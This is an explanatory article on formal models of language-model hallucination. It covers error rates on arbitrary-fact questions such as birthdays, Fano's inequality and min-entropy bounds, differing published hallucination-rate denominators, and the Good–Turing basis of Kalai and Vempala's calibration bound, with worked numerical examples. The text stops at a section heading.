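# Formal models of hallucination: error rates on arbitrary-fact questions and answer entropy

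## What are an arbitrary fact and a hallucination in these models?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, and a hallucination is a plausible but false statement in its output. Formal models of hallucination use statistics and information theory to work out how often such statements must occur. The simplest models cover only short questions with one correct answer, because falsehood is hard to define in essays and conversations. The usual example is a question about a person's birthday.

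In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The question "What is 17 times 24?" can be answered with a rule, which gives 408 and also works for pairs of numbers that appear nowhere in the training text. No rule gives Paris as the capital of France, but the training text repeats the fact often, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely err on capitals. A private person's birthday has no rule behind it either, and it may appear in one obituary or nowhere in the training text.

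An arbitrary fact is one that can't be inferred from any pattern, so a model can know it only if it met the fact in training. That Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary in this sense, as is a person's birthday, though it is much better known. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, illustrates the idea with pet photographs. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the two apart. If each picture is instead labelled with the pet's birthday, the program will keep making errors however advanced it is, because birthdays are essentially random.

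### A model as a probability distribution

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt c (the question, with any instructions), it assigns each possible response r a probability p̂(r|c), and these probabilities add up to 1. The program builds a response word by word, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The response is drawn at random according to these probabilities. One question can yield three different dates because the model spreads its probability over many dates and each attempt is a new draw.

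Developers set the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give the word that actually comes next as high a probability as possible. This produces a base model. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so pretraining rewards only resemblance to the text. In post-training, developers adjust the base model's behaviour, for instance with human ratings of its answers, often to reduce hallucinations.

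The theorems about arbitrary facts mainly concern base models and assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates of hallucination with real training text, which contains errors.

### The definition

Definition 1 in the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues turns the birthday example into mathematics. It has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | For one person's birthday |
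|---|---|---|
| μ(c) | the prompt distribution: the probability that prompt c comes up | high for Einstein, tiny for most people |
| R_c | the candidate set for prompt c | the 365 dates of the year |
| a_c | the one correct answer, a member of R_c | say, 14 October |
| α_c | the probability that the training text answers the prompt | say, 0.7 |
| ⊥ | abstention | "I don't know" |
| E_c | the errors: every member of R_c except a_c | the other 364 dates |
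| V_c | the valid responses: a_c and ⊥ | 14 October and "I don't know" |

Each prompt's correct answer, a_c, is drawn uniformly at random from the candidate set, independently of the answers to other prompts. A real person's birthday is fixed, but the random draw reflects that someone who hasn't seen the date has no reason to think one day of the year more likely than another. Because the draws are independent, learning other people's birthdays, even ten thousand of them, doesn't help a model predict a new one.

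When prompt c appears in the training text, the correct answer follows with probability α_c and an abstention follows with probability 1 − α_c. If α_c is 0.7, the prompt is followed by 14 October about seven times in ten and by "I don't know" the rest of the time, but never by a wrong date. The training text therefore gives a base model examples of abstention to learn from, so a lack of such examples cannot be the only reason models hallucinate.

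The definition makes some simplifications. It gives each fact a single written form, so dates need a fixed format, and the 365 candidate dates leave out 29 February. It also excludes questions with several correct answers.

The error rate, err, is the probability that the model's response to a random prompt is an error. It equals the sum, over all prompts, of the prompt's probability μ(c) times the total probability that the model gives to wrong answers. If 90% of questions are about Einstein's birthday, which the model always gets right, and 10% are about a stranger's, for which it gives a wrong date 70% of the time, the error rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. Because common questions count for more, a model can get most people's birthdays wrong and still have a low error rate if users mostly ask about celebrities.

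*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses the same uniform and independent draw and describes it as a worst-case model of "long-tail" knowledge, the many facts that few texts mention. Real questions are often easier because a name or the context may hint at the answer.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. For M equally likely candidates, this equals log2 of M. An unknown birthday with 365 equally likely dates therefore has an answer entropy of log2 of 365, or about 8.5 bits.

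Answer entropy is the uncertainty about the correct answer. It differs from output entropy, which measures how much a model's own answers vary when the question is repeated. For example, a model that always answered "1 January" would have an output entropy of zero, but if the fact was absent from its training data, the answer entropy would still be 8.5 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one quantity by learning another. If you learn the season of a stranger's birth, about 91 possible dates remain. Log2 of 91 is about 6.5, so you have learned 2 of the 8.5 bits needed to specify the birthday.

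Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to a trained model, and write I(A; p̂ | c) for the information that the model carries about the correct answer A to prompt c. If the model has stored a birthday perfectly and anyone can read it off, this information is the full 8.5 bits. If the training data contained nothing about that birthday, it is exactly zero, because the answers to other prompts are independent of it. If the model learned only the season, it is 2 bits.

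### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct, and so on. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. The 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence.

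A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong almost every time it answers. Suppose a person's birthday is absent from a model's training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each date is correct with that probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but any date it names will be wrong 99.7% of the time. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) builds a complete model along these lines. The model reproduces the training distribution exactly for facts in its training data. For other facts, it abstains at the rate expected in the training text and otherwise picks a candidate at random. With α_c at 0.7, when asked for a birthday absent from its training data, it abstains on 30% of attempts, names a wrong date on 69.8% and names the right one on 0.2%.

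Calibration also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the separate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

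The theorems need only a weak form of calibration, measured on the responses to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold (1/364 for birthdays). The gap between these responses' share of the model's output and their share of the training text is called δ. If they make up 65% of the output and 60% of the text, δ is 0.05. A model with no information about the answers can reach δ = 0 by giving every response the same probability.

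Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave those responses too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities by one factor, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would fit the training text better. Once training has settled at its best fit, no such improvement remains, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. For post-training, by contrast, Kalai and colleagues argue that an aligned model should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

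### Which errors count

In the arbitrary-facts model, a hallucination is any wrong candidate, meaning any response in E_c. Everyday usage is broader because it also covers errors that contradict the prompt, which researchers call intrinsic. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the prompt shows that there is one. Researchers call an error extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, as a wrong birthday does.

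The definition is broad in that it ignores how confidently an answer is stated. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They regard a wrong answer preceded by an honest "I'm not sure, but" as a hypothesis, which the user can treat as one. The arbitrary-facts model classes every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for hedged answers. SimpleQA's grading likewise marks an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect, even if the answer is hedged. Kalai and colleagues call their three-way division deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged answers. The definition treats a wrong "possibly 3 July" and a wrong "certainly 3 July" as the same mistake, though little is lost by this when the answer is a date.

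### Three rates under one name

Even when the definition of an error is the same, published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30.

- As a share of all questions, its wrong answers come to 30 out of 100, or 30%. Zhao and colleagues use this measure, and so does OpenAI when it equates the error rate with the rate of hallucination.
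- As a share of attempted questions, they come to 30 out of 70, or 43%. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reports this figure as the hallucination rate "when not refused".
- As a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, they come to 30 out of 60, or 50%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics, define the rate this way, with partly correct answers counted among the 60. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of healthcare assistants, likewise divides by all incorrect responses, refusals among them.

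The choice matters a great deal for real models. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models, from which all three rates follow:

| | Right / wrong / abstained | Of all questions | Of attempted questions | Of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 40 / 30 / 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 / 26 / 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 / 75 / 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

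A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate among attempted questions. By that measure gpt-5-thinking-mini looks poor, since more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. The error rate among questions not answered correctly measures the model's tendency to guess when it lacks the answer. A model that never abstains and gives no partly correct answers scores 100% on this second measure, however much it knows, unless it answers every question correctly.

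Two models can have similar scores on one measure and very different scores on another. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it attempted and Haiku on about 58%. Haiku attempted far fewer questions, but its answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

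Zhao and colleagues express the share of all questions answered wrongly as the rate of answering times the error rate among answers. In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.43, or 0.30. The share also equals the fraction of questions not answered correctly times the hallucination rate among those questions, or 0.6 × 0.5.

In the theorems, err is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, with abstentions counted as valid, so a published hallucination rate may have to be converted before it can be compared with a theoretical bound. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, puts the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, at 54. Those two figures imply that the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and between 4% and 5% wrongly, so its err is less than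 half of its published hallucination rate.

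## How does the entropy of the answer bound the error rate?

A model that must name a birthday it has no information about is wrong 364 times out of 365. With M equally likely answers, the error rate of a blind guess is 1 − 1/M, or 50% for a coin toss and 92% for one of twelve months. The method of guessing makes no difference. A model that always answers "1 January" and a model that picks a new date each time will both be right about once in 365 questions.

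The answer entropy here is H = log2 M bits, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1/M = 2^(−H), and each additional bit halves it.

A trained model often has partial information, though. It may have seen some birthdays and not others, or learned the season of a birth but not the date. Fano's inequality covers these cases by setting a minimum error rate for any given amount of information. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s to relate mistakes in reading a noisy signal to the information lost in transmission. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest and arguably the most versatile tool for proving that no algorithm can beat a certain limit.

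### Deriving Fano's inequality

Suppose you ask a model for someone's birthday and it answers "3 July". A friend who knows the correct date then tells it to you in two steps. Let A be the correct answer, R̂ the model's response and P the probability that they differ.

1. The friend tells you whether the model was right. This is a yes-or-no message, so your uncertainty about it is that of a biased coin that lands heads with probability P. In bits, it is h(P) = P × log2(1/P) + (1 − P) × log2(1/(1 − P)).
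2. If the model was right, you already have the date and the friend has nothing to add. If it was wrong, the friend names the correct date, which is one of the M − 1 other candidates. Your uncertainty about this message is at most log2(M − 1) bits, and the friend has to send it only a fraction P of the time.

The two messages together settle the correct answer. The uncertainty that the model's response left open, H(A|R̂), therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about the messages:

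H(A|R̂) ≤ h(P) + P × log2(M − 1)

This is Fano's inequality in full. To get a simple lower bound on the error rate, round the right-hand side up. The term h(P) is never more than 1 bit, and log2(M − 1) is slightly less than log2 M, so H(A|R̂) is at most 1 + P × log2 M. The left-hand side equals the answer entropy minus the information in the response, or H(A) − I(A; R̂). Rearranging gives

P ≥ (H(A) − I(A; R̂) − 1) / log2 M

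One step remains, because this formula contains the information in the response, whereas the quantity of interest is the information in the model. The response comes from the model alone, so it can't carry more information about the birthday than the model does, however long the model reasons before answering. Putting the model's information, I(A; p̂), in place of the response's can only lower the bound, which therefore still holds:

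**error rate ≥ (answer entropy − information the model holds − 1 bit) / log2 M**

When the candidates are equally likely, the answer entropy is log2 M and the bound becomes 1 − (I + 1)/log2 M, where I is the information the model holds. Zhao and colleagues state it in this form for language models. They count an abstention as a failure to answer correctly, so their version bounds err as defined earlier only for a model that always answers.

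### The bound for birthdays

A birthday has 8.51 bits of entropy. If a model has 4 of those bits for each birthday, a little under half, its error rate is at least (8.51 − 4 − 1)/8.51, or about 41%.

The simplified bound is close to the full inequality here, which gives 41.5%. The gap is larger at the extremes. For a model with no information, the simplified bound is 88%, while the full inequality gives the true error rate of 99.7%. With only two candidates, the simplified bound is useless, as Scarlett and Cevher point out. For the question of which twin was born first, the entropy and log2 M are both 1 bit, so the bound is (1 − I − 1)/1, which is never above zero. Here the full inequality reduces to h(P) ≥ 1 − I, so a model with half a bit of information must err at least 11% of the time, and a model with none must err half the time.

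You can also fix a target error rate and work out how much information a model would need to reach it. To get no more than 10% of birthdays wrong, a model has to hold at least 7.2 of the 8.5 bits, and to get no more than 1% wrong it needs 8.3. Low error rates require nearly the whole date for nearly everyone. (How many bits a model can store is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

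The bound depends on what the grader accepts. Scarlett and Cevher give a version that allows near misses, which divides the number of candidates by the largest number of correct answers that any one response could cover. If a grader accepts any date within three days of the true one, each response covers seven dates, so the effective number of candidates falls from 365 to about 52. Log2 of 52 is 5.7, so a model with 4 bits of information about the date must still miss by more than three days at least 1 − 5/5.7, or about 12%, of the time.

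Fano's inequality also puts a ceiling on accuracy. With equally likely answers, the share of correct answers can't exceed (I + 1)/log2 M, which is 59% for a model with 4 bits of information about each birthday. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ceiling to questions that require a model to combine several facts from a long text supplied with the question. Wan and colleagues replace I with the entropy of the model's output, because an output can't convey more information than its entropy, and replace log2 M with the amount of information the question requires. They report that the accuracy of two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions closely followed the predicted curves. Those curves also depend on an assumed formula for how the required information grows with the length of the text and the number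 of reasoning steps, so the agreement isn't a test of Fano's inequality alone. The ceiling falls gradually, although Wan and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a "cliff". After the ceiling starts to fall, the required information has to double before the ceiling reaches 50%.

### Why the same 4 bits allow very different error rates

Fano's inequality gives a minimum, and many models with 4 bits per birthday do much worse than 41%.

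A model that has memorised 47% of birthdays and has no information about the rest holds 8.51 bits about each memorised birthday, or an average of 4 bits per birthday overall. If it must always answer, it gets nearly all of the other 53% wrong, so its error rate is about 53%.

Another model might narrow every birthday down to 23 dates, perhaps because its training text places each person's birthday party in a particular three-week period. This divides the 365 possibilities by about 16, or 2 to the power of 4, so this model also holds 4 bits per birthday. It has to pick one of the 23 dates, and it is wrong about 96% of the time.

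It is possible to reach the minimum of 41.5%, but only in an odd way. Imagine that the only source on birthdays is a register in which a careless clerk replaced 41.5% of the dates with other dates picked at random. A model that memorised the register and repeats it will be right 58.5% of the time. The register carries exactly 4 bits per birthday, so no model with that much information can do better. (The theorems about arbitrary facts assume error-free training text. Fano's inequality doesn't.)

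What distinguishes the register from the other two cases is that its mistakes have no pattern. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, prove that Fano's inequality becomes an equality under two conditions. The error rate must be the same whichever answer the model gives, and when the model is wrong, every other candidate must be equally likely to be correct. If either condition fails, the model's answers carry more information than their error rate requires, and Karim and colleagues split the surplus into one part for each condition. The same algebra works for everything a model holds about a birthday, as well as for the answer alone:

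| What the model holds | Error rate | Bits that this error rate requires | Surplus bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for everyone, 41.5% of them wrong at random | 41.5% | 4.0 | 0 |
| The correct date for 47% of people, nothing about the rest | 53% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A range of 23 dates for everyone | 96% | 0.1 | 3.9 |

For the model that memorised 47% of birthdays, the surplus bit is the knowledge of which dates it has memorised. This knowledge works like a label on each date reading "known" or "unknown", and because the split is nearly even, the label carries almost a full bit. The label can't supply a missing date, so it helps only if the model may abstain. The register has no such labels, so a model that memorised it gets more birthdays right but can't tell which ones.

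For the model with the 23-date ranges, nearly all of the information goes into narrowing down answers it still gets wrong. An exact-match grader gives no credit for that, but a grader that accepts any date within three days of the true birthday can. If the 23 dates are consecutive and the model names the middle one, it will be close enough about 30% of the time, so its error rate falls from 96% to 70%. For the model that memorised 47% of birthdays, the same change in grading lowers the error rate only from 53% to 52%.

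A model can also make more errors than the bound requires because it fails to use information it holds. Karim and colleagues tested this with prompts that assigned a word to a label, added filler text and a competing assignment, and then asked for the original word. In one setting, the small model Qwen2.5-3B preferred the correct word, out of about 50 candidates, in only 25.5% of trials. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires only about 0.65 of a possible 5.6 bits of information about the word. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations recovered the correct word in 74% of the trials in which the model had chosen a wrong one. By the same formula, 74% accuracy requires about 3.3 bits. Karim and colleagues treat the 3.3-bit figure as a rough guide, because looking only at failed trials may change the entropy of the answer. Even so, the activations contained much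 more information about the word than the model's answers did.

Much of the looseness in the 4-bit bound comes from averaging. An average of 4 bits per birthday could mean that the model has a little information about everyone's birthday or complete information about some people's. If you know how the information is distributed, you can apply Fano's inequality to each question separately and then average the results. Scarlett and Cevher state a conditional version that does this and also lets you leave out questions for which the bound is negative. For the model that memorised 47% of birthdays, applying the simplified bound of 88% to only the other 53% raises the overall bound from 41% to 47%. The full inequality gives 99.7% for each unknown birthday, which raises the overall bound to 53%, the model's actual error rate.

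### Unequal answer probabilities

So far every candidate has been equally likely. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues drop this assumption and let the correct answer to prompt c follow any distribution π_c over the candidate set R_c. The bound keeps its shape:

Pr[R̂ ≠ A | c] ≥ (H(A|c) − I(A; p̂ | c) − log 2) / log |R_c|

Here |R_c| is the number of candidates, M. The formula holds for logarithms in any base, and in base 2 the log 2 term is the 1 bit from before. The only change is that the answer entropy, H(A|c), is now smaller than log |R_c|. Zhao and colleagues note that when the distribution is highly skewed, the entropy is small and a model can be right most of the time by giving the most probable answer.

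For example, suppose that a country's officials didn't know when half of the population was born and recorded 1 January for all of them, while the other half's birthdays are spread evenly over the remaining 364 dates. The answer 1 January has a probability of 1/2, which gives log2(2) = 1 bit. Each other date has a probability of 1/728, which gives log2(728) ≈ 9.51 bits. The answer is 1 January half the time and another date half the time, so the entropy is the average of the two values, about 5.25 bits.

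A model that knows this pattern but nothing about the individual should answer "1 January", and it will be wrong half the time. Fano's inequality also gives 50%, from (5.25 − 0 − 1)/8.51. The bound is tight because this distribution satisfies the condition for equality. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that a best guess achieves equality in the full inequality if and only if the most likely answer always has the same probability and all the others are equally likely.

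Suppose instead that a letter shows someone was born between 1 March and 7 April, and each of those 38 dates is equally likely. Log2 of 38 is 5.25, so the entropy is the same as before, but even the best guess is wrong 37 times out of 38, or 97% of the time. The answer entropy alone therefore doesn't determine the error rate. With 365 candidates and 5.25 bits of entropy, the best guess can be wrong anywhere from 50% to 97% of the time.

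In the second case, the bound is loose partly because of the choice of M. If you count all 365 dates as candidates, Fano's inequality still gives a minimum error rate of only 50%. If you count only the 38 dates that remain possible, the full inequality gives 97%, which is exact. But removing impossible answers doesn't help if the letter might be mistaken, because every date then keeps a small probability, so M is 365 again and the bound is loose.

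A question with more entropy can be easier to answer. If one answer has probability one half and a million others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 11 bits, compared with 8.5 bits for an ordinary birthday. Yet the best guess is right half the time, whereas a blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365. Entropy averages over all the possible answers, including the many improbable ones, but the chance that a single guess is right depends only on the probability of the answer guessed.

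### Min-entropy and the upper bound

If p_max is the probability of the most likely answer, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p_max. The min-entropy is log2 of 1/p_max. It expresses the same quantity in bits, so it determines the best guess's error rate exactly:

error rate of the best guess = 1 − 2^(−min-entropy)

The example with 1 January has a min-entropy of 1 bit, which gives an error rate of 50%. The example with 38 equally likely dates has a min-entropy of 5.25 bits, which gives 97%.

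When a model holds more information about some people than others, p_max varies from person to person. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) describes the classical definition of min-entropy for such cases. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely answer given what the observer has seen, averaged over everything the observer might see before the logarithm is taken. The three models with 4 bits per birthday all leave 4.5 bits of ordinary entropy, so ordinary entropy can't rank them by error rate. The min-entropy they leave does rank them, at 0.8 bits for the faulty register, 1.1 bits for the model that memorised 47% of birthdays and 4.5 bits for the model with the 23-date ranges.

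Min-entropy also leads to an upper bound on the error rate. Ordinary entropy is the average of log2(1/p) over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. No answer has a probability above p_max, so every term in that average is at least log2(1/p_max), and the average must be too. The entropy H is therefore at least as large as the min-entropy. It follows that p_max is at least 2^(−H), and so

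error rate of the best guess ≤ 1 − 2^(−H)

The two sides are equal when all the possible answers are equally likely. The bound also holds on average over many people, with H as the average remaining entropy. This is because 2^(−H), the minimum chance of a correct guess, is convex, so for a given average entropy, uneven knowledge can only raise the average of 2^(−H). Sason and Verdú also list a bound of half the remaining entropy in bits, which is tighter when less than 1 bit remains.

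For birthdays, with every date equally likely at the outset, the bounds combine as follows:

| Bits held per birthday | Bits remaining | Simplified lower bound | Full lower bound | Upper bound for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 88% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 65% | 66% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 41% | 42% | 96% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 18% | 21% | 82% |
| 8 | 0.5 | none | 3.5% | 30% |

In the last row, the rule of half the remaining entropy lowers the upper bound from 30% to 26%. For a model with no information, the two bounds are equal, so they determine its error rate exactly. With partial information, the range between the bounds is wide, and where a model's error rate falls within it depends on what the information is about. A model that has learned only the season of every birth has 2 bits of information and an error rate of 98.9%, the top of its range.

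The lower bounds hold however a model chooses its answer, but the upper bound assumes that it gives the most probable one. Language models normally draw their responses at random, which can produce more errors. In the example with 1 January, a calibrated model that draws dates in proportion to their probabilities answers "1 January" half the time and is right half of those times. Its other answers are almost never right, so it is wrong about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the best guess. Drawing answers this way always gives less than twice the best guess's error rate, by an inequality due to Cover and Hart that Sason and Verdú also list. When all the candidates are equally likely, drawing at random does not raise the error rate, because no guess is better than any other.

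## Why should errors be about as common as facts seen only once?

A model that must name a birthday it has no information about is wrong 99.7% of the time. To predict its overall error rate, you also need to know how often such birthdays come up. Nobody can count the facts that a body of text leaves out, but the number of facts that appear in it exactly once is a clue to how often the missing ones come up.

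### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a model's training text consists of ten posts, each giving one person's birthday. Four posts are about Ana, two are about Ben, and Chloe, Dev, Ema and Farid have one each. The missing mass is the probability that the next post from the same source will give a birthday that isn't in the first ten. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate, the share of posts whose fact appears exactly once. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

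This works because you can treat each post in turn as if it were the next one, and check whether it would be new to someone who had read the other nine. Ana's and Ben's posts would not be new, because other posts give the same dates. The remaining four would be. Since four of the ten posts would be new, you can expect the eleventh to be new about 40% of the time. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) interprets the estimate as this kind of "leave-one-out" test.

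Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the rule at Bletchley Park during the Second World War while working to break German Enigma ciphers. Good (1953) later explained it using animal species in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. If n₁ of the N animals in a random sample are the only ones of their species in it, the probability that the next animal belongs to a species not in the sample is about n₁/N. Good credited Turing with the underlying formula, which requires almost no assumptions about how common each species is.

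The estimate is slightly too high on average, because the test compares each post with nine others and the eleventh post has ten before it. Suppose there are 100 equally common facts and 100 documents. The probability that a document's fact appears in none of the other 99 is 0.99^99, or 37.0%. The probability that the next document's fact appears in none of the 100 before it is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. For n documents, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average.

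Chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/n in the worst case, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.78/√n. Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the typical error is below one percentage point with 10,000 documents and below a tenth of a point with a million.

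### Kalai and Vempala's model

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. Their main example is a sentence reporting that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a program that predicts text well should treat the sentence as likely. But any sentence of this kind that the program makes up will almost certainly be false.

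In their model, the program writes documents without a prompt, so there are no questions and no abstentions. (Kalai and colleagues added both in the later model.) The hallucination rate is the probability that a generated document contains a false statement. There are four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement of the kind under study.
- The training documents are independent draws from a single, unchanging source, and all their statements are true.
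- False statements far outnumber true ones. If a city has 1,000 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, there are a million possible reports of one person's lunch on one day, and only one is true.
- After training, nothing distinguishes one unseen statement from another. This is the regularity assumption, and it has two parts. "Regular facts" means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. "Regular probabilities" means that they all have the same expected frequency in the source.

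In a regular world, some facts can still be much more common than others. For example, you could choose the true statements at random, rank them in random order and make the tenth one a tenth as frequent as the first. This world is regular because you can't tell from the training data which unseen statements are true or which of them rank highly.

In practice, unseen statements are rarely equally likely. For example, once a post reveals where someone had lunch on Tuesday, any report that places that lunch elsewhere must be false. Kalai and Vempala also allow an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely as the average one, which weakens the bound. People who eat the same lunch every day would make r very large, but a model could learn their habits and might then hallucinate less.

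### Measuring miscalibration

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. Kalai and Vempala instead compare the probability that a model generates a statement with the statement's frequency in the source.

To measure calibration, we group statements to which the model gives the same probability, or nearly the same, and replace each statement's frequency in the source with the average for its group. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match these averages. Otherwise, its miscalibration is the total variation distance between the two, which is the sum of the amounts by which the model's probabilities exceed these averages. It ranges from 0 to 1.

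Suppose statements in the training data make up 60% of what the source produces and unseen statements make up 40%. A model repeats the training statements 95% of the time, choosing among them evenly, and spreads the other 5% evenly over all the unseen statements. It gives the first group 35 percentage points too much probability, so its miscalibration is 0.35. To become perfectly calibrated, it only has to change its split to 60% and 40%. It doesn't have to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, because calibration averages over both within each group.

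This measure applies to statements, whatever their wording, because calibration on single words would be too weak a requirement. Old "trigram" programs, which choose each word based on the previous two, are naturally calibrated on the next word, yet they produce mostly gibberish. But any statement can be worded in a huge number of ways, so calculating a real model's miscalibration may be infeasible.

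### The bound

Let n be the number of training documents, e^(−s) the largest possible ratio of true to false statements, and γ the probability that the bound fails (Kalai and Vempala write δ). If the world is regular, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

**hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)**

The third term on the right, the sparsity term, allows for the chance that a made-up statement happens to be true. The last term, the sampling term, allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, and the sampling term is about 6.2/√n.

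The table shows the calculation of the bound for a million documents, half of which contain a fact that appears only once, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.05. The calculation assumes exact regularity.

| | Lunches, 99% confidence | Birthdays, 99% confidence | Birthdays, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements per true one | 999,999 | 364 | 364 |
| Singleton rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
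| Miscalibration | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Sparsity term | 0.03 points | 82 points | 8 points |
| Sampling term | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Minimum hallucination rate | 44% | none | 36% |

For lunches, the last two terms hardly matter. For birthdays, the sparsity term makes the bound useless at 99% confidence, even though a made-up birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is because the proof turns a small average into a guarantee in a crude way.

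### Why the bound holds

The proof follows the missing mass from the source to the model's output in three steps.

1. The missing mass is close to the singleton rate. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and its possible error becomes the sampling term.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does. Any difference counts as miscalibration, apart from one small loss. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, averaging can move some probability from the unseen ones to the seen ones. Unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, and regularity means that none of them is expected to be common, so the loss averages at most e^(−s).
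3. Almost all of the probability on unseen statements falls on false ones. The model may spread it widely or concentrate it on a few favourites. Either way, each unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, so the share that lands on truths also averages at most e^(−s).

Steps 2 and 3 together lose at most 2e^(−s) on average. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its average, so the loss exceeds 3e^(−s)/γ with probability at most 2γ/3. The remaining γ/3 covers the sampling error.

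A model trained on the ten posts could reproduce all six birthdays perfectly, including those of Chloe, Dev, Ema and Farid, who appear only once each. Its errors would come from the 40% of its output about people not in those posts. The four matter because seeing so many people only once suggests that the source mentions many more people whom the ten posts missed.

The singleton rate is a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, and some hallucinate much more, such as one that generates every possible statement with equal probability. But no proof could raise the minimum by much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks an unseen statement at random with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise, which is usually the case, repeats a training statement. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is never above the singleton rate.

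A model can also avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. If it only repeats training statements, it never hallucinates, but its miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass. So Kalai and Vempala don't consider hallucination inevitable. They note that post-training often reduces hallucination and makes calibration worse.

A model can predict text accurately and still rarely hallucinate, so the theorem needs calibration as a separate condition. Kalai and Vempala show this with an example. Any model can be changed to write only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behave as before the other 1%. The changed model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its score for predicting text worsens by at most log2 of 100, or 6.6 bits per document, which is small compared with the entropy of a long document.

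### Daily events and publication titles

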